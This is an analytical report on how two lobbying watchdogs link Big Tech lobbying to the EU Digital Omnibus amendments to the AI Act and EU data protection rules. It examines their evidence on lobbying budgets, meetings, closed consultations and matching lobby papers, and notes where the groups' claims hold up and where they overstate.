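# Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl on Big Tech lobbying behind the EU Digital Omnibus

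## The two watchdog groups and the proposed changes to the AI Act

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, argue that the European Union's Digital Omnibus follows the demands of large technology companies. Their main evidence is a comparison of the text that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 with position papers from companies such as Google and Meta and from their trade associations. They also cite records of lobbying budgets and meetings.

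The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. One part, the AI omnibus, amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The other part, the data omnibus, amends the rules on data protection, cookies, data sharing and security incident reporting. Parliament and the Council altered the AI omnibus, which has been in force since July 2026. The Council did not agree its position on the data omnibus until October 2026.

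### The groups and their publications

Corporate Europe Observatory works in Brussels and also follows other industries, including pesticides. LobbyControl is a German organisation that campaigns on three themes: lobbying rules, lobbying on climate policy, and the power of digital corporations. It asks the public for donations, supporting memberships and bequests.

Both groups oppose the Digital Omnibus, which they call "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". They use "Big Tech" to mean the largest technology companies, most of them American. Their main study of the package ends with an appeal to readers to press Parliament and national governments to reject it. Because the groups have taken a side, their descriptions are worth checking against the Commission's text, which is public.

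Their work on the subject began on 29 October 2025, three weeks before the proposal, with a study of lobbying budgets. They found that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending had grown by a third in two years, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) by the news service Agence Europe. In November 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory published an article on the Commission's meetings with industry. The two groups' main publication is *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), which sets eight proposed changes beside passages from lobby papers. Agence Europe dates it to 14 January 2026 in *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification 'omnibus'*.

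The follow-up, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, came out in German on 28 October 2026. Duffy (2026) wrote it with Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory. It covers the lobbying of national governments over the data omnibus and what those governments later did with part of the Commission proposal that the January analysis examined.

### How the EU amends a law

In the EU, an omnibus is a proposal or package that changes several existing laws at once. The Commission drafts it. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, then each settle a position. Their negotiators work out a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and the law passes only if both Parliament and the Council adopt that text. The November 2025 proposal therefore had no legal force, and companies could influence the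 outcome both while the Commission was drafting and while Parliament and the Council were amending.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Bans on AI practices with unacceptable risks have applied since February 2025, and duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Most of the rules that had not yet taken effect in November 2025 concerned high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that comes under one of the EU product laws in Annex I.

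The company that develops a high-risk system, its provider, must manage the system's risks, train and test it on data that meet quality criteria, and write technical documentation. The provider must also make the system accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must have a quality management system, assess whether the high-risk system complies with the law before selling it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Organisations that use such systems, the deployers, also have duties, including training staff.

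These duties are broadly worded. Companies can meet them by following harmonised standards. These are technical documents from European standards bodies that turn phrases such as "human oversight" into requirements engineers can implement and test. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what will satisfy the authorities.

### The Commission's reasons

In the memorandum that opens its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission pointed to the late standards and to member states' delays in naming the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that assess products. It warned that companies and public authorities would face much higher costs if the high-risk duties still began on time. It had gathered these complaints through public consultations, a panel of small firms and a "reality check" (a meeting where invited companies and others describe problems in applying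 a law).

The proposal was part of a general European Commission programme that aimed to cut administrative burdens by 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. Two days after the proposal, the Commission showed member states a set of slides, *Digital Omnibus* (2025), which presented the package as the seventh in a series of simplification measures. The Commission expected it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029.

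The AI omnibus accounts for a small share of that. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) gives the Commission's estimate of the savings as up to €429.5 million a year. Dropping the duty to train staff in AI would save €222.75 million, delaying the high-risk duties between €68 million and €204 million, and extending small firms' privileges to somewhat larger ones €2.5 million. At the upper end, these three items make up almost the whole sum, leaving very little for the other changes, including the end of registration that the groups attack.

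The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It described the amendments as "technical in nature" and saw no policy options worth comparing. Niestadt notes that the Commission's guidance requires an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. The Commission had such a choice over the delay, because it could have set fixed dates instead of making the start depend on standards.

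The Commission cited late standards only as a reason for the delay. For the other two changes to the AI Act that the groups criticize, it cited the cost of registration and the need to find bias in AI systems of every kind.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

Under the proposal, the high-risk duties start only after the Commission confirms that companies have adequate support, in the form of harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties then apply after 6 months for the sensitive uses in Annex III and after 12 months for systems in regulated products. If the Commission decides too late or not at all, the duties start anyway on a final date.

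William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, gives the original dates. The longest possible delay is the time between those dates and the final dates.

| High-risk AI systems | Original start | Wait after the Commission's decision | Final date | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
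| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The groups write of a postponement of "almost a year and a half", which fits the sensitive uses but not the regulated products. The delays for both categories are also upper limits. If the Commission had issued its decision on 2 December 2026, for instance, the duties would have started on 2 June 2027 for sensitive uses, ten months late, and on 2 December 2027 for products, four months late. To bring the start forward from the final date, the decision would have had to come before 2 June 2027 for sensitive uses and before 2 August 2027 for products.

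Euronews (2025) reported on 29 October 2025 that the Commission was not considering a pause, or "stop the clock", for the AI rules, but the Commission proposed one three weeks later.

The groups say the delay lets companies release risky systems "without any safeguards" for at least a year. This is overstated, because the proposal does not change the dates of the existing bans, and data protection and product safety law continue to apply. Citing the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, the groups add that delaying the high-risk rules would also obstruct the bans and so keep practices such as emotion recognition on the market for longer. Since the bans already apply, the delay would have to obstruct their enforcement.

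The transitional rules give grounds for a stronger objection, which the groups do not raise. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The proposal would move this cut-off along with the start date. The Commission added that a single unit sold before the cut-off exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sold a hiring tool in the autumn of 2027 could then keep selling it without ever meeting the high-risk duties, if it left the design unchanged. On the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on how often providers redesign their software and what the authorities treat as a significant change.

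### The end of registration for exempted systems

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts systems in sensitive areas from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only carry out a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that sorts job applications by date might qualify, while one that ranks the applicants would be much harder to exempt. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify.

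The original Act required the provider to document its assessment and, under Article 49(2), to register the system in an EU database. The groups describe registration as a "transparency failsafe" that lawmakers added because companies would otherwise be assessing their own systems out of public view.

The Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2) and the list of information that providers would have had to enter. It considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that by definition pose no significant risk. This reasoning assumes that providers have classified their systems correctly, which registration would help outsiders check.

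Under the reworded Article 6(4), a provider would still have to document its assessment that a system is not high-risk before putting it on the market, and give that assessment to a national authority on request. The groups are therefore wrong that the change would remove "any possibility of public oversight" and leave companies "without any accountability mechanism". They are right that the public would lose access to information about these systems, since journalists, researchers and people affected by a system have no right to request the document. Authorities can request an assessment only if they know the system exists, and they could no longer learn that from the database. Providers would still have to register systems they regard as high-risk.

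### Sensitive data for detecting bias

EU data protection law gives special protection to some personal data, such as data on ethnicity, health, sexuality, political beliefs and union membership. But a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a recruitment system rejects more people from one ethnic group. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to use such data to detect and correct bias.

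The Commission proposed replacing that provision with a new Article 4a. Article 4a(1) largely keeps the old permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, where the processing is "necessary and proportionate". The groups correctly report that the exception would cover all AI systems, but the passage they quote as evidence comes from Article 4a(1), which covers only high-risk systems.

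The company must meet six conditions. It can use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job. It must limit re-use of the data and protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, and its records must explain why it needed them. The first paragraph lists all six conditions. The second carries them over in a clumsy sentence that refers to the safeguards "set out in this paragraph", although that paragraph contains none of its own. The Commission's explanatory text leaves little doubt that the conditions were meant to apply to everyone.

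The proposal also lowered the threshold for using the data, requiring only that the processing be necessary. Niestadt reports that the Council later reinstated a standard of "strict necessity".

Under the heading "Using your sensitive data to train AI", the groups warn of intrusive data gathering. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data only to find and correct bias. The wider permission to train AI on such data is in the data omnibus, and the groups conflate the two. Their other objection is stronger. Citing research, they argue that statistical correction of data sets is often ineffective and misses many forms of discrimination. If so, companies would collect more sensitive data without necessarily reducing discrimination. The Commission answers that systems outside the high-risk class can also discriminate, and that their developers need a legal basis to look for it.

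### The other changes

The groups paid less attention to the rest of the AI omnibus. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI; the Commission and the member states would instead encourage them to do so. Small mid-caps, firms that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. Providers whose generative AI was on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to mark its output as artificial. The Commission also wanted more testing of AI under real conditions and an EU-level testing scheme.

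Some supervision would move from national authorities to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The office would oversee AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (the Commission's example is ChatGPT), and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that this would require 53 full-time posts. The change would mainly affect the largest technology companies. They may well prefer dealing with one regulator instead of many, but their duties would stay the same and the regulator could fine them.

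The data omnibus is the larger part of the package, and five of the groups' eight comparisons concern it. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, data in which codes have replaced names would no longer count as personal data for a company that lacks the means to identify the people behind them. Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, to train and operate AI with personal data under certain conditions. The Commission also proposed to move the cookie rules into the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, with more exemptions from consent. It further proposed to merge several data-sharing laws into one and create a single point for reporting security incidents. The groups' other two comparisons on data concern people's right to a copy of their own data, which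 companies could refuse in cases of abuse, and looser limits on decisions that a computer makes alone.

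## Lobbying budgets, meetings and closed consultations, and the Commission's reply

The groups take their budget figures from the EU transparency register, a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their budgets, staff and interests. Companies and trade associations declare their budgets as a band, such as €500,000 to €599,999, rather than an exact sum. For their study of 29 October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the lowest value of the band declared by each organisation in the digital industry. The one exception was the band up to €10,000, which they counted as €5,000, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated German news report.

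### Declared spending from 2021 to 2025

The groups had made similar counts in 2021 and 2023. Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* gives the number of organisations for the 2021 count, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) for the 2023 count, and TechCentral.ie (2025) for the third.

| Count | Organisations | Declared yearly spending | Average per organisation |
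|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | €97 million | €158,000 |
| 2023 | 651 | €113 million | €174,000 |
| 2025 | 733 | €151 million | €206,000 |

Lobbying budgets rose by €38 million, from €113 million to €151 million, which is the 33.6% increase the groups quote. The 2025 count covers 13% more organisations than the previous one, and the average declaration rose by 19%. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The Brussels Times reported that the number of lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 full-time equivalents over the same two years. Of these, 437 hold access badges for the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

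The €151 million is spending by the whole digital industry, which is much wider than Big Tech. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists the ten largest spenders as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, the trade association DigitalEurope, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. Together they declared €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier. The hundreds of smaller spenders account for about €29 million of the industry's €38 million increase. Their combined budgets grew by roughly 40%, faster than those of the top ten.

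Some of the largest companies raised their lobbying budgets sharply. Amazon added €4.2 million and reached €7 million, the same as Microsoft and Apple. Microsoft and Meta each added €2 million, which took Meta to €10 million. These four companies declared about a fifth of the industry's total.

DigitalEurope's budget rose by €1.2 million. Its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told The Brussels Times that the growth was due to the spread of digital technology in manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other European industries. She also spoke of "huge concern" among European chief executives about complex regulation. Amazon said it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers.

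### The June 2026 league table

In June 2026, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory jointly published *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which puts the technology sector's declared spending at €73 million. This is about half the earlier figure because the league table covers only organisations that declare €1 million or more, which in this sector means 23 companies and associations instead of 733. Several leading companies had increased their budgets again, including Amazon, to €9 million, and Apple, to €8 million.

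LobbyControl says the 23 organisations' spending has grown by 57.8% since 2020. The method probably exaggerates the growth, because the groups chose the organisations by their 2026 budgets and then looked up what those organisations had declared in 2020. This left out any organisation whose budget had fallen below €1 million in the meantime.

In October 2025, the groups said that the ten biggest digital spenders outspent the ten biggest in pharmaceuticals, finance and car making three times over. The gap with finance is much smaller in the league table, which covers all organisations declaring at least €1 million and puts technology at €73 million and finance at €66.75 million. Finance's total is spread over 37 organisations, so its ten largest account for a smaller share of it than technology's do.

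Organisations declare all these figures themselves. The register is voluntary, and nobody can fine an organisation for a false entry. The groups believe their totals are too low, because they use the bottom of each band and suspect some companies of under-reporting. But when they complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's secretariat made corrections worth €47.7 million, of which €45.3 million were reductions and deleted entries. The groups also excluded 16 of 189 entries from the 2026 table as implausibly high. These errors came from many industries and do not show that the digital figures are wrong, but totals based on the bottom of each band could still be too high.

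### What a lobbying budget can buy

Organisations declare spending for their most recent completed year, so much of the €151 million was spent in 2024, well before the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus. The money also paid for work on many other laws. The register does not break down budgets by law, so it does not show how much the industry spent on the AI Act.

The spending does show how much capacity companies have to lobby. A company with a large Brussels office can follow a proposal through every stage, comment on each draft and ask to meet everyone involved in the decision. Few civil society organisations can do that across all of EU digital law.

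Large lobbying budgets do not guarantee success, however. The industry was already spending about €100 million a year when the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, laws that LobbyControl credits with reining in Big Tech. The budgets grew by about half between 2021 and 2025, while the Commission went from proposing new rules to proposing to loosen them. LobbyControl also points to a September 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister advising the Commission, which singled out data protection and the AI Act for criticism. It also cites the pressure that the Trump administration began to put on the EU over its digital rules after taking office in January 2025. Companies may also have hired more lobbyists, and so spent more, because the EU had passed more laws that affected them.

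### Meetings with the Commission and Parliament

*Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that Big Tech representatives had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. The total is 378, or 2.9 for each of the period's 129 weekdays, which must be the source of the "three lobbying meetings a day" that the groups claim in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Counting weekends, the average is about two a day. The Commission meetings alone average 1.1 per weekday, in line with the groups' statement, quoted by Kroet, that there was more than one a day.

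MLex reported that AI was the most common subject of lobbying in this period. The totals do not show whether a declared meeting on AI concerned the delay of the high-risk duties, the rules for general-purpose models or something else. They also leave out contacts with more junior officials, who often do much of the drafting, because the Commission's disclosure rules cover only its members and staff in management positions.

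LobbyControl cites a count by the news service Table.Media of meetings held by members of the commissioners' private offices in 2025, across all policy areas and not just digital ones. Companies accounted for 40% of the meetings, business associations for 29% and non-governmental organisations for 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. Business therefore had more than four meetings for each one held by a non-governmental organisation. This was better access than its numbers would suggest, since companies and trade associations outnumber non-governmental organisations by less than two to one in the register as a whole.

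### Meta's meetings with far-right members

In their January 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl wrote that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous five-year term. They counted members of the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots for Europe and the Europe of Sovereign Nations as far right. That label is debatable for the first group, which also includes more conventional conservative parties such as Belgium's N-VA.

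A change in Parliament's disclosure rules affects the comparison between the terms. Until November 2023, only members with a formal role on a law, such as committee chairs and the rapporteurs who draft Parliament's position, had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Parliament then extended the duty to all members. For most of the previous term, a far-right member without such a role could meet Meta without disclosing it, so the single recorded meeting is likely to be an undercount.

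The number of such members also grew. In July 2019 the two groups then in this part of the chamber, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Identity and Democracy, had 135 members. There are now about 180, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. This increase of a third explains very little of the rise from 1 to 38.

The wider disclosure duty explains more of the increase, though probably not all of it. The duty was in force for the last eight months of the old term, about six of them before Parliament broke up for the election campaign. At its recent rate of roughly two meetings a month, Meta would have met these members about a dozen times in those six months, but the record contains at most one meeting. Some members may have been slow to follow the new rule, but a real increase is more likely.

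The groups say Meta made the far right a "particular priority". This is harder to judge because they do not say how often Meta met other members. Far-right members hold a quarter of the seats, so a company that lobbied all parties evenly would have about a quarter of its meetings with them. The groups report that Meta met four far-right members in the week of 8 December 2025, and that most of the entries for these meetings mention the Digital Omnibus. They also report that Google attended a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six members from France's Rassemblement National a few days after the proposal came out.

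Vranken told The Brussels Times that the companies were preparing for the vote in Parliament. The centre-right European People's Party had already passed an earlier omnibus, on corporate sustainability rules, with far-right support, and could do the same with this one. If that was the purpose, the meetings are evidence of an effort to shape Parliament's position, but they do little to explain the text the Commission had written.

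CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, denied that its own meetings with far-right MEPs had increased. It declined to comment on individual companies' activities, so its denial does not contradict the figures for Meta. Meta did not answer The Brussels Times. Meta, Google and Microsoft also did not respond when the Business and Human Rights Centre invited them to reply to the groups' allegations for *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

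### The reality checks of September 2025

The Commission also sought out companies itself. In September 2025 it planned five "reality check" discussions to prepare the Digital Omnibus, one each on AI, cybersecurity, data, privacy and digital identity. Bertuzzi and Tar (2025) report in *'Reality check' discussions for digital amendments arranged by EU Commission* that companies, trade groups and civil society were to take part.

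On 16 October, Vranken asked the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, for the names of the organisations invited to or present at the five meetings. EU law gives the Commission 15 working days to answer such requests. On 6 November, the last day of this period, DG Connect extended the deadline to 27 November, saying it had to consult other services. Vranken objected that the law allows an extension only in exceptional cases, such as a request for very long documents, and that this request was for a list of participants. The new deadline fell eight days after the Commission was due to publish its proposal. DG Connect later sent a reply with four attachments.

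Corporate Europe Observatory's November article called the Commission's meetings with industry "secretive". The June 2026 league table lists 138 participants in the five meetings, including 114 companies and 9 civil society organisations. Companies made up 83% of participants, which is close to the average for such meetings. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory examined 22 reality checks on various subjects and found that business made up 79% of participants on average and that eight of the checks had no civil society participants.

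The purpose of the meetings explains some of the imbalance. Companies know best which forms are duplicates and which deadlines are impractical, because they have to carry out the duties in these laws. They know less about how much a duty helps the people it protects. An AI provider can report what it costs to register a system, for instance, but a journalist or a rejected job applicant would know more about how useful a public register is.

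The figures are also limited evidence about Big Tech because they combine five meetings, only one of them about AI, and do not separate Google or Meta from a European bank or a small software firm. They do not show what anyone said, so minutes would be needed to establish whether participants described practical difficulties or proposed changes to the law, and whether the Commission had already decided on those changes.

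### The Commission's reply

A spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the Commission "firmly rejects" the groups' allegations. The spokesperson said the Digital Omnibus came out of a "comprehensive, transparent process" in which civil society, small firms and academic institutions had "equal opportunity to provide input", and that the Omnibus would benefit all businesses, "from factories to start-ups".

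The record of consultations partly supports this. In slides shown to member states, the European Commission listed three public consultations, on AI, cybersecurity and data, along with a call for evidence, a panel of small and medium-sized firms, and the reality checks. Anyone could respond to the public consultations and the call for evidence. The Commission published the submissions to that call, and the groups took many of the industry demands in their January analysis from them. According to the slides, participants saw the GDPR as balanced and did not ask for a general reopening, though some wanted targeted changes.

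The description does not fit the reality checks, because the Commission selected the participants and others did not have an equal opportunity to contribute. The Commission also exempts these meetings from the disclosure rules that apply to its other meetings with lobbyists. Even the open consultations favour organisations with the staff to write detailed legal proposals.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

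The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, is now investigating the exemption. She handles complaints about EU institutions and can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. A civil society organisation complained on 29 April 2026, according to the Ombudsman's case record, and Anjinho opened case 1029/2026/KR on 2 July. The inquiry covers reality checks in general, with the Digital Omnibus as one example.

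The legal dispute is about an exclusion in two Commission decisions of December 2024. These decisions set the transparency rules for meetings with lobbyists but exclude meetings held to answer "direct and specific requests" from the Commission for facts, data or expertise, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry into transparency of Commission's 'reality checks' with stakeholders* (2026). The Commission argues that reality checks fall under this exclusion. The complainant argues that every stage of EU decision-making, including the simplification of existing laws, should be open to meaningful scrutiny.

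In a letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures that 'reality check' consultations meet transparency requirements*, Anjinho (2026) asked how it tells a request for expertise from a consultation on policy, whether it has written criteria for this, and whether anyone checks that officials follow them. Anjinho also asked how the Commission keeps business interests from dominating and whether participants must declare their interests. The letter included a request for a list of all reality checks in 2025 and 2026 and any lists of participants that the Commission had not published.

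The Commission had already said that its departments announce reality checks on their websites and include the findings in synopsis reports, impact assessments or explanatory memoranda. Practice varies, and the competition department, for example, posts conclusions from its own checks on the Commission's *Implementation dialogues and reality checks* page. The AI omnibus had no impact assessment, and an explanatory memorandum comes out only with the finished proposal. Anjinho therefore asked how citizens, trade unions and academics could see the contributions while the Commission was still drafting.

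Anjinho had raised similar concerns in an earlier inquiry into the Commission's law-making. The Ombudsman found that the Commission's commitments had "not dispelled" doubts about whether it could ensure a transparent and inclusive process, according to a press release from the environmental law organisation ClientEarth. In the reality checks case, Anjinho gave the Commission until 18 September 2026 to reply.

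## Industry lobby papers compared with the Commission's text

For each of the eight changes in their January 2026 analysis, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl give the Commission's wording, describe the effects they fear, and quote position papers from companies and trade associations. Seven of the eight changes align closely with Big Tech's positions, according to a summary by the campaign group The Good Lobby. The exception is automated decision-making, where the two groups think lobbying by insurers was decisive.

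Most of the quotations come from responses that companies sent to the Commission's call for evidence in October 2025, a few weeks before the proposal. Others come from papers and letters to the German and Danish governments. Only one quoted passage, Google's amendment on access requests, contains draft wording for the law itself, and the Commission chose different words. The comparison therefore relies on similar content, and its strength depends on how specific each demand was and who else made it.

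### Delay

CCIA Europe (2025) asked the Commission to delay the AI Act until at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or technical standards became available. DigitalEurope wanted the same interval after harmonised standards were published, but only for the high-risk duties. The Commission adopted the central idea of tying the start date to standards, but it granted the full 12 months only for AI in regulated products and set final dates that apply regardless of standards. On the day of the proposal, CCIA Europe complained that companies might have only six to 12 months to prepare.

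Meta (2025) asked for much more. It wanted to pause the whole Act so that the EU could rewrite it, and to delete the chapter on general-purpose AI models. The groups quote the request for a general pause, but the Commission proposed a delay only for high-risk systems. Elsewhere in the same submission, Meta asked to suspend the high-risk rules until standards and guidance were in place, which is much closer to the Commission's proposal.

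Other businesses wanted a delay too. AmCham EU, which represents American companies from many sectors, had asked in *Digital Omnibus* (July 2025) for 12 months after the standards, in almost the same words as DigitalEurope. Another submission in Germany's lobby register, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, calls for at least 24 months. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology firms, welcomed the delay because standards and official testing schemes were missing, but warned the Commission against giving foreign incumbents new advantages.

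The missing standards gave the Commission an obvious reason to act. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the AI changes as "calibration, not capitulation", partly because national authorities still had to hire staff. But in October, when the Commission was reportedly not considering a pause, companies and officials already knew that the standards would be late, so the missing standards alone do not explain why the Commission later proposed one.

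Pressure from companies or from governments might explain it. Meta's submission said the governments of Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Poland and Czechia wanted simpler AI rules. It also cited a speech by Mario Draghi, who had called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Denmark later told other member states that longer deadlines should remain the main objective of the AI omnibus, according to comments published by the Council of the EU.

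### Registration

DigitalEurope asked the Commission to abolish the registration of AI systems, along with the EU and national databases. Dot Europe, another association with Big Tech members, asked only that providers be exempt from registering a system if they could give concrete reasons why it posed no significant risk. The Commission proposed essentially what Dot Europe asked for and kept the EU database for high-risk systems. DigitalEurope therefore got only part of what it wanted, although Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call the proposal "completely in line" with both associations.

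Demand for this change also came from outside Big Tech. None of the five AI Act requests in Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025) concerns registration. KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, wrote that the end of registration for exempted systems responded directly to its own position. It said the same of three other changes: the conditional start of the high-risk duties, the end of the duty to train staff, and more testing schemes. The European AI Forum also saw KIBV's demands on delay and registration in the Commission's text. Anyone who applied Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's method to KIBV would find four matches and could just as easily conclude that KIBV had shaped the AI omnibus.

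Late standards cannot explain this change, and the saving is small. Commission staff estimated it at €100 on average, according to epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, an open letter against the change. Industry demand is therefore a more plausible explanation here than it is for the delay. Another plausible explanation is the Commission's general target for cutting administrative burdens, which gave officials a reason to look for any duty they could delete.

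### Sensitive data

Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, asked the Commission to let developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, not only in high-risk systems. The Commission extended the exception for high-risk systems to other AI systems and to models. Google had argued that AI can discriminate whatever its risk class, and the Commission gave a similar reason.

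This is the closest of the three AI Act matches. The main difference is that the Commission attached six conditions to the use of the data, and neither quoted request mentions them. CCIA Europe (2026) welcomed the wider legal basis in January.

This match is better evidence of influence than the match on delay because the request was so specific. The evidence would be stronger if the groups had checked whether smaller developers or researchers studying discrimination, who may also need such data, had asked for the same thing.

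### Cookies

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on confidential communications, requires websites to ask for consent before they store or read most cookies. Google suggested that the Commission either delete this rule and leave cookies to the GDPR, or exempt more uses from consent, such as measuring a site's own audience, limiting how often a person sees an advert, and preventing fraud. Microsoft suggested the same two options.

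The Commission moved the rules for cookies that involve personal data into the GDPR and listed uses that need no consent, including audience measurement by a service for its own purposes. This closely matches Google's paper.

The cookie rules are the part of the data omnibus that DigitalEurope likes least. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), the association objects that the Commission's text still normally requires consent for reading data from a device. It wanted companies to be able to rely on any legal basis in the GDPR, including legitimate interest. It also opposes the Commission's plan for browsers and devices to pass on users' consent choices automatically, because this could block uses for which the law does not require consent. Google, by contrast, had accepted a consent requirement for personalised advertising.

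### Access requests

The Commission proposed letting a company refuse a person's request for a copy of their data, or charge a fee for it, if the person abuses the right to request one "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

The groups trace this change to a paper that Google wrote for the German government. Google sent the 36-page document to the digital ministry on 16 August 2025 (Bundestag lobby register, 2026). Google's test would have let a company refuse a request when answering it required "disproportionate effort", given the scope of the processing and the cost. A company with huge amounts of data about a user could then have rejected an honest request because it was expensive to answer. The Commission's test depends instead on the person's motive, so it might allow a company to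 turn away a dismissed driver who wanted the data for a lawsuit, even if answering cost almost nothing.

The Commission's text is much closer to the German government's 23 October paper, *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025). Germany listed "abusive purposes" among the grounds for refusal and asked for a lighter burden of proof on companies. According to the Commission's accompanying analysis, cited by the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, the German paper contributed to the package.

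The groups respond that Big Tech was behind the German proposal. Some evidence supports this, because Germany also included a disproportionate-effort test, two months after Google had sent its paper. Germany's test was narrower and covered first requests that a person declined to specify more closely. But the Commission left the test out, so the element most likely to have come from Google did not reach the Commission's proposal. The German employers' association BDA (2026) was still asking for the test in March 2026.

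Germany's stated reasons also went beyond technology companies. It described people who tie up public authorities with requests and others who use requests to gather evidence for court cases.

### Automated decisions

The GDPR restricts when a computer can make decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, without human involvement. A company can use such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract. The Commission proposed to add that a decision can meet this condition even if a human could have made it.

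The groups again rely on a quotation as evidence of the insurers' role. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, wanted the law to treat the rule on automated decisions as a right that people can invoke, not as a prohibition. The Commission instead dropped the word "right" and wrote that companies may make such decisions "only" under listed conditions. Insurers would gain from the looser test of necessity, but Insurance Europe does not request it in the quotation. Calling the insurers' role "decisive" therefore goes further than the evidence. CCIA Europe, which the groups also quote here, had only complained that several EU laws define automated decisions differently.

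Insurance Europe (2026) replied on 20 February that its input was meant to clarify existing rules. It said people would keep the right to ask for human intervention and to contest a decision. It gave the example of a motor policy sold through an app, where the customer submits a photo of the car and the system calculates the premium immediately.

Insurance Europe also disputed the groups' account of a 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. The groups write that the court barred banks and insurers from using credit scores based on profiling to decide on loans. Insurance Europe is right that the court imposed no such general ban. The court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, in which case the legal conditions for such decisions apply. Insurance Europe did not say whether its lobbying had affected the proposal.

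### Court rulings, governments and the direction of influence

Another of the seven matches is the narrower definition of personal data, which DigitalEurope had requested for data in which codes replace names. However, the Court of Justice had already ruled in September 2025, in case C-413/23 P, that whether such data is personal can depend on whether its holder has the means to identify the people concerned.

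DigitalEurope says the proposal merely codifies the case law, while the groups say it replaces a universal protection with a subjective one. The ruling helps explain why the Commission took up the subject that autumn. But the Commission chose the wording itself, and it added that data do not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify someone.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, had already accepted in a non-binding opinion that companies could sometimes rely on legitimate interest to train AI. CCIA Europe asked for a binding rule. The Commission proposed one and added an unconditional right for people to object, which DigitalEurope wants to remove.

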